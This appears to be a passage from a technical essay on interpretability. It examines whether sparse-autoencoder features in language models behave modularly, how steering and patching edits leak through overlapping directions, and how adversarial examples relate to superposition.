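Causal editing is the closest of the three to a modularity test. The researchers copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. A dictionary with nearly random directions did as well as a trained one, so passing this test is weak evidence that the latents are the model's variables. The random dictionary may have done well partly because the method learns which latents to copy. With 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions,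 it may find a combination that works even if no single latent corresponds to a feature.

"Near random" is less strict than it sounds, though. In the dictionary that matched full training on causal editing, training could move each direction as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction that started perpendicular to a feature could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. When the directions were completely frozen, the causal editing score fell to about 0.6.

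Shi and colleagues point out that on two other layers, trained and near-random dictionaries both scored about 0.5 on causal editing, so the test could hardly distinguish them there. Other tests separate good dictionaries from bad ones more clearly. When Makelov and colleagues tried to control how GPT-2 small handles names by editing a few latents, a frozen dictionary did markedly worse than a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

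### Overlap in the weights

Even a dictionary with exactly the right directions would not show which connections between features belong to the network's mechanism. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has w₁ as its input weight vector, so that its weights from the three features are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A researcher looking only at these weights might conclude that the network had learned to treat features 2 and 3 as evidence against feature 1. But the weights may be negative only because the directions overlap.

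Chris Olah and colleagues discussed this problem, with low stated confidence, in a 2025 note on what they call interference weights. They describe a weight between two superposed features as a mix of the circuit's logic and effects that come only from the features' overlap.

In terms of feature values, the neuron's equation is

R₁ = ReLU(f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃)

Changing f₂ doesn't alter this equation, so the network is modular if the equation counts as one mechanism. If the real mechanism is R₁ = ReLU(f₁), the same experiment shows f₂ leaking into R₁. A researcher might tell these cases apart by retraining the network from another seed. Weights that reflect the circuit's logic should reappear, while weights due to overlap should change with the arrangement of the feature directions. The cases would be harder to distinguish for features that overlap because they occur together, since training may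 give them similar directions each time.

### When any algorithm fits

Researchers could try using interventions to choose the variables, accepting those for which the network responds to swaps as some algorithm predicts. Work on causal abstraction usually allows only linear maps, such as rotations, between activations and variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network perfectly to any algorithm.

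Two of the assumptions suggest why. The first is that different inputs give different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can work out the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The second is that, for each possible output, some activations make the later layers produce it. After a swap, the map can therefore translate the algorithm's new state into activations that give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, and further swaps of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

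Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary". With flexible maps, untrained, randomly initialised language models matched an algorithm for this task on 100 per cent of swaps. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the algorithm, although they can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues agree that allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but researchers must then assume, before any experiment, that the network stores the variables linearly. The restriction is a bigger drawback when features outnumber dimensions, because no linear map can then give each feature its own coordinate. A sparse autoencoder is a compromise, since its encoder is non-linear but very simple. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. However,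 they found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so researchers might learn something about the network itself by comparing the simplest map that works on a trained network with the simplest that works on an untrained copy.

Simple maps still don't guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered. They found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly on their own. They also tested two algorithms, one that checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and another that checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both matched the network perfectly under swaps,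 and there were 159 perfect ways in total to map them onto its neurons.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses: adopting stricter or additional criteria, or pragmatically requiring only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Paulo and Belrose take a similarly pragmatic view of dictionaries, treating them as useful ways to divide up activation space rather than lists of the features a model truly uses. An interventionist can accept much of this, since many sets of variables can support true causal claims under Woodward's definition. But a pragmatist can't say that superposition makes *the model's features* non-modular, only that one set of variables is less modular than another.

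### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim that evidence about a feature can support:

1. Representation: the activations contain some information about the feature.
2. Accessibility: a stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to within a stated error.
3. Identification: a method recovers the feature's direction itself.
4. Functional substitution: replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour.
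5. Causal deployment: intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it.

Evidence for one level doesn't automatically support those below it. Modularity matters mainly for the fifth level, because a fat-handed intervention can change behaviour through another pathway. It also matters for the sixth, because predicting the result of a new combination of interventions relies on the other equations staying the same. A researcher can reach the fifth level for a particular vector without reaching the third, but she needs both to say that the model's own feature for French is a separate cause.

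### Models with known features

The best way to separate bad variables from real leaks is to use networks whose features are known. Artificial activations like those of Korznikov and colleagues aren't enough, because they have no later layers for a leak to affect. Models that play board games come closer. According to Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a chess model and used the latents to reconstruct the board, with a score of 0.85. Dictionaries for an untrained copy scored 0.01, so the result reflects something the trained model had learned. Simple linear classifiers scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of what the model had learned. But the rules of chess specify only the state of the board, not the variables a model uses to represent it.

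A more decisive experiment would use a network built with chosen feature directions and later layers that read them in a known way. A researcher could steer along the true directions and measure the leaks, then train a dictionary without using those directions and repeat the measurements by steering along the matching latents. Any extra leaks in the second set would come from bad variables, and any missing ones would be leaks that the dictionary hides. The features would need realistic correlations and frequencies, which nobody knows for a language model, so the results would not automatically apply to one.

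Bal's 2026 work, which Shi and colleagues also describe, does part of this in a toy setting. Bal examined 22 known features whose directions a dictionary had recovered with a cosine above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, the latents for 2 of these features were inactive whenever the feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17. Setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so an ablation would suggest that the feature has no effect, even though the dictionary had recovered its direction almost exactly.

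## How far interventions leak in trained language models

Geometry sets a minimum for the overlap between feature directions, but it doesn't determine how much an edit affects the output. Experiments are needed to measure the leak, which is the change an edit causes in other outcomes through overlapping directions.

### A bound on the gap

The bound on the effect of steering that Miller and colleagues prove comes from comparing two calculations. In the ideal case, a matrix A turns the feature values Z directly into scores for the possible outputs. In the model, A acts on the read-outs DᵀDZ, where the columns of D are the feature directions. After a researcher raises feature j by δ, the two sets of scores differ by

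A(DᵀD − I)(Z + δeⱼ)

where I is the identity matrix and eⱼ is a list with 1 in place j and 0 elsewhere.

Turning scores into probabilities at least halves any difference between them. Suppose also that K randomly chosen features are active at a time, with independent values that have mean zero and variance σ². Averaged over features, the expected squared gap between the two sets of probabilities is then at most

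½ ‖A‖² S (Kσ² + δ²)

where S is again the total squared overlap per feature and ‖A‖ the most that A can stretch a vector. The Kσ² part is interference that exists without any steering. With 20 active features, steering adds more than this once δ exceeds about 4.5σ.

The theorem gives a reason to reduce overlap, but it gives little information about the size of the leak. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities can't exceed 2. With S at its minimum of 27.4 for the Gemma dictionary and ‖A‖ equal to 1, the steering part of the bound reaches 2 when δ is only 0.38, so it rules nothing out for larger values of δ. Miller and colleagues found the bound loose in their numerical example, which stores 12 features in 8 dimensions, though the gap shrank as they reduced the average squared overlap. The theorem also assumes that the model reads its features linearly, so it leaves out the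 thresholds that could remove much of the interference.

### Swapping names in Gemma 2 2B

Miller and colleagues tested whether less overlap between directions makes edits cleaner. They inserted the 65,536-latent autoencoder after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, so that all information passed through it. They fine-tuned four versions of the autoencoder, penalising the squared inner products between directions with a weight of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. They then froze the directions and fine-tuned the language model around each version, using maths problems throughout.

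Each training step applied the penalty to a random sample of 1,024 latents to save computation. The latents in a sample of that size could all be perpendicular to one another in a layer of width 2,304, but those in the full dictionary could not. The measured overlap fell steadily as the penalty rose.

Miller and colleagues used 30 school maths problems, with each of 12 male names in turn, and replaced each name's latent with the latent for each of the 11 others, giving 30 × 12 × 11 = 3,960 cases. Wherever the old name's latent was active, they switched it off and set the new name's latent to 200. They chose 200 after trying values from 10 to 500, partly because at that value the old name almost never appeared in the answer.

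With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of answers, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. Accuracy on the maths stayed between 60.1 and 65.8 per cent for every combination of penalty and inserted value. They also compared each answer with the answer the same model gave before the swap:

| Penalty weight | Share of the original answer's tokens kept, in order | Divergence in latent use |
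| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The divergence is zero when two answers use the latents in the same proportions. An isolated swap should keep most of the wording and change few latents, so a more isolated swap scores higher in the second column and lower in the third.

### How much the experiment shows about leakage

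The rise from 62.2 to 74.9 per cent measures whether the edit achieved its aim. An edit can become more effective without having fewer side effects, so the table is better evidence about leakage. The strongest penalty improves the table's two measures by only 0.010 and 0.008. The two middle settings are worse than no penalty on both, even though they also reduced overlap.

Each penalty weight had only one dictionary, so the confidence intervals that Miller and colleagues report cover the choice of problems but not how much the results would change if the dictionaries were retrained. The divergence at a penalty weight of 10⁻⁶ is 0.032 higher than with no penalty. If that difference comes from chance variation between training runs, an improvement of 0.008 could too.

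Even a perfect swap would score above zero on divergence, because different names activate different latents. A useful baseline would be the divergence between answers to a problem about Mike and the same problem rewritten about Jacob. Any excess over that baseline would come from the edit.

The results for other concepts are also mixed. On problems about animals, the strongest penalty raised the share of tokens kept from 0.761 to 0.819, but the confidence intervals for divergence overlap. On problems about locations, divergence fell from 0.236 to 0.182 and the share of tokens kept fell slightly, though the paper's main text reports a significant gain in tokens kept for locations. Accuracy on the animal problems was 72.5 per cent with the strongest penalty and 62.8 per cent without one. That difference would be evidence of less damage from the swap only if both models solved the unedited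 problems equally well.

Miller and colleagues repeated the name swaps on Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta, with 14,336 latents after layer 12 of 16. Stronger penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strongest also removed the old name more reliably. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the name is not a cause of the numerical answer, so a correct maths answer after the name is swapped shows only that the edit didn't disrupt the arithmetic. It doesn't show that someone could change a feature the arithmetic depends on, such as a quantity or an operation, without disturbing the rest of the calculation.

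Training for orthogonality looks like a promising remedy but has drawbacks. In Gemma, training with the strongest penalty left about two-thirds as many latents in use as training without one. Storing a third fewer features lowers the minimum overlap per feature by roughly a third, so some of the benefit may come from having fewer features rather than from arranging them better. The language model also changed during training, so none of these figures measures leakage in ordinary Gemma.

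### From read-outs to outputs

A leak that looks large in the read-outs may have no effect. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Braun and colleagues on the direction along which activations at one site in a model varied most. At every position in the text after the first, replacing the value along that direction with values from other inputs did not change the model's behaviour. Yet an ordinary sparse autoencoder had 593 latents devoted to that direction. If someone measured leaks by counting disturbed latents, an edit that disturbed all 593 would look like a very bad leak.

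Shi and colleagues describe an institutional report that split concept vectors into two parts. The first, built from 16 directions chosen with a linear approximation to the model, contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Exchanging this part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for exchanging the remainder.

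If concept vectors usually look like this, steering with a whole vector mostly moves the activations in ways that don't contribute to the intended effect. The figures cover only that effect, so the rest of the vector might still change other outputs. The report used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

Benchmarks can test for side effects directly by scoring whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves others alone. RAVEL introduced this approach in 2024. The causal-editing test on "Paris" and "Tokyo" also uses it, but near-random directions can do well on that test. A single score for both requirements also doesn't show whether a dictionary lost points because its edits failed to change the target attribute or because they changed others.

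Researchers often want to steer several features at once, and the leaks accumulate. With evenly spread directions in the Gemma layer, steering one feature by 20 moves another read-out by 0.41. Steering ten features by 20 each would typically move that read-out by about 1.3 if the shifts had random signs, and by 4.1 if they all had the same sign.

### Adversarial examples as a worst case

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Interference is one explanation, because an attacker can change many features that overlap with a target feature, each by too little to notice, and together these changes can shift the target's read-out substantially.

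The overlap figures for the Gemma dictionary imply that an attacker can cause far more interference than a random change would. Suppose she can change the feature values by any amounts whose squares add up to 1. Changing only the target feature moves its read-out by 1. Spreading the change over all the other features, in proportion to their overlap with the target, moves it by √27.4, or about 5.2. A random change of the same total size would typically move it by about 0.02, so the worst case is roughly 250 times the typical one.

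Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled in their toy networks as superposition formed. They noted that this kind of vulnerability also has compelling explanations that don't involve superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested for causation in both directions between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition and left the networks more vulnerable. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. Among the networks they compared, those without this training had about twice as much interference on average.

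Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in ResNet18, an image classifier, because they couldn't control superposition there. They also couldn't measure it directly, so they used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a stand-in. Autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions of the network more accurately, which fits the theory. But training for robustness might also simplify the activations in some other way, for instance by discarding fine detail in the images.

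*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because the researchers knew the feature directions. An image classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, so researchers can read the overlaps between these vectors from the weights without training a dictionary. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the last one and varied its width to control how much the class vectors had to overlap.

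The researchers used only the weights to predict how an attack that turns one class into another would affect the scores of unrelated classes. For example, an attack that made a truck look like a car lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten classes represented in two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions, where the classes no longer had to overlap, it fell to 0.16.

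In a simpler artificial task, they found that none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded once every class had its own dimension. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary for it.

These results show that interference can change a trained network's output, and that its geometry can predict which other outcomes change. They don't measure how much ordinary steering leaks in a language model. The networks classified images, the tightest one was right only 59 per cent of the time, and an attacker searches for the combination of small changes that does the most damage. Steering is most like these attacks when a researcher uses an optimiser to find a vector that produces a given output, since that search may also exploit interference.

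### Edits that wake a dormant pathway

An intervention can mislead without changing the read-out of any other named feature. Suppose one coordinate of a layer is 1 on French text and 0 on English text, but later layers don't use it. A second coordinate is always 0, but if it were positive, later layers would make the model write French. The mechanism the model actually uses to choose a language is elsewhere in the layer.

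A researcher patches the direction halfway between the two coordinates, copying its value from a French run into an English one. The French run has coordinates (1, 0) and the English run (0, 0), so the patched run has (1/2, 1/2). The second coordinate is now positive, and the model writes French. She might conclude that this direction is where the model stores language.

Patching either coordinate alone would have no effect, because the first doesn't affect later layers and the second has the same value in both runs. The combined patch works because the first coordinate supplies information about the language and the second supplies a route to the output, although no input ever connects them.

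Makelov, Lange and Nanda drew attention to this possibility in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would want to accept can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the subspaces were trained and tested. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 result as an interaction between directions that later layers ignore and dormant directions, which don't vary between inputs.

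The two sides can agree about what the patch does. In the example, "this patch makes the model write French" is true, but "the model uses this direction to choose its language" is false. The first claim is enough for a researcher who only wants to control the output, but one who wants to explain the model's ordinary behaviour has to show that the part of the direction that later layers read also varies between natural inputs.

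### Activations that no input produces

Edited activations may differ from any the model produces by itself, and dormant pathways are one case of this wider problem. Grant and colleagues proved that patching individual coordinates avoids it exactly when the set of natural activations contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. This condition is independent fixability applied to the activations that inputs produce.

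Few shapes meet this condition. If the natural activations fill a solid convex region, that region must be a box aligned with the axes. A disc of radius 1 centered at the origin fails, because copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues also compared natural and edited activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. With all three, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural samples differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

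A change along a direction that later layers ignore is harmless for most purposes. To show how other changes can be harmful, Grant and colleagues constructed a small circuit that recognises class A when the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs makes the sum positive by activating the third unit, which no natural input activates. The intervention looks like a successful switch to class A, although it doesn't reproduce how the circuit recognises natural class A inputs.

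They then extended the circuit with a context value and a third class, C. The same edit gives class A when the context value is below 0.75, but class C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Without the edit, a context value in that range would not produce class C. A researcher who tested the edit only at context values below 0.75 would miss the switch to class C.

Grant and colleagues built these harmful cases by hand and didn't look for them in a language model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, credits them with showing that a "non-trivial fraction" of large patching effects are spurious, but Grant and colleagues report no such fraction.

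The library flags an edited activation when its distance from the natural average exceeds 2, measured relative to how much natural activations vary. Natural activations can also fail this test, because if they follow a normal distribution in m dimensions, their typical distance on this scale is √m, which is 48 for a layer of width 2,304. A fixed threshold of 2 therefore makes sense only if the library adjusts the distance for the number of dimensions.

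Avoiding leakage can make an edit less natural. For the three directions in a plane, suppose that each input activates at most one feature and that only feature 2 is active, at 1. Adding w₁ then gives an activation vector 0.87 away from the nearest natural one. Adding 2w₁ + w₂ instead leaves the second read-out unchanged, but the result is 1.73 away from the nearest natural vector, twice as far.

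Grant and colleagues suggest training alignments to keep edited activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In an artificial task, this reduced their measure of distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy, and the resulting alignments transferred better to classes they hadn't been trained on. In a language model, it reduced the distance and preserved accuracy as long as the extra training term had a small weight. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

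### Consequences for the weaker conditions

The evidence bears on each weaker form of modularity in a different way.

| Condition | What the evidence implies |
| --- | --- |
| One intervention in a stated background | A claim about the feature needs evidence that the effect didn't come through a dormant pathway. |
| Invariance within a range | Some patching experiments multiply feature values by up to 15, which may be far outside the range in which the other equations hold. |
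| Modularity on the active set | Even if a researcher can set the active features separately, the edited activations may switch on a pathway that no input uses. |
| Approximate modularity | In the Gemma example, a worst-case change moves a read-out about 250 times as far as a random one, so a bound on the average leak doesn't cover the worst case. |
| Modularity of blocks | This may suit networks whose related features overlap most. Stevinson and colleagues found the vector for "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes, but they didn't test blocks. |
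| Modularity relative to permitted interventions | A simple model can predict swaps correctly even if they work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Testing in new contexts makes this less likely. |
| Conditional irrelevance | The constructed circuit violates it, because the same edit has different results depending on the context. |

### Measuring the leak in an unmodified model

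The last layer of a language model is a good place to start because its directions are known. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B has activations of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, each with its own weight vector. If these vectors had length 1, each would have, on average, a total squared overlap of at least 30 with the others. A researcher can calculate exactly how adding one token's vector to the final activations changes every other token's score. This would show how much of the overlap remains at the output, but it wouldn't measure leakage between features such as French and Paris in earlier layers.

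For an earlier layer, she could choose pairs of features and a separate outcome for each, such as the language of the next word for French and the probability of naming the city for Paris. She would first steer along each feature's own direction to find tⱼ, the change in feature j's outcome per unit of its read-out. If interference passes through the later layers unfiltered, steering feature i by δ should change feature j's outcome by

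δ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ tⱼ

For example, with δ = 5, an overlap of 0.1 and tⱼ = 2 percentage points, the predicted leak is 1 point. If she observes 0.2 points, later layers have removed about four-fifths of the leak. Repeating this comparison for many pairs would show whether the side effects grow with the overlap, as they should if overlap causes them.

Three comparisons would help rule out other explanations. Steering along random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the outcomes. Testing pairs of features that are related in meaning but overlap little would show how much of the effect is due to meaning, since French text may make Paris more likely even without overlap. Rewriting the prompt, for instance by translating it, would show how much Paris normally changes with the language. She should use strengths that occur on natural inputs and report how far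 the edited activations are from natural ones.

The result would still depend on the dictionary, so she should repeat the measurement with dictionaries trained from several random seeds. She could also check it against features she can define without a dictionary, such as the language of the text.

With the simplest bound in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a researcher who fixes the number of random tests in advance needs about 18,400 to estimate the average leak to within 1 percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. Other methods in the paper let her check the results as they come in and stop early. One of them needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments.

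A researcher who finds a bad leak can test more cases like it without biasing her estimate of the average leak, as long as she gives those extra cases less weight. To find the largest leak, she would have to search for the prompts and edits that cause it, as an attacker would.
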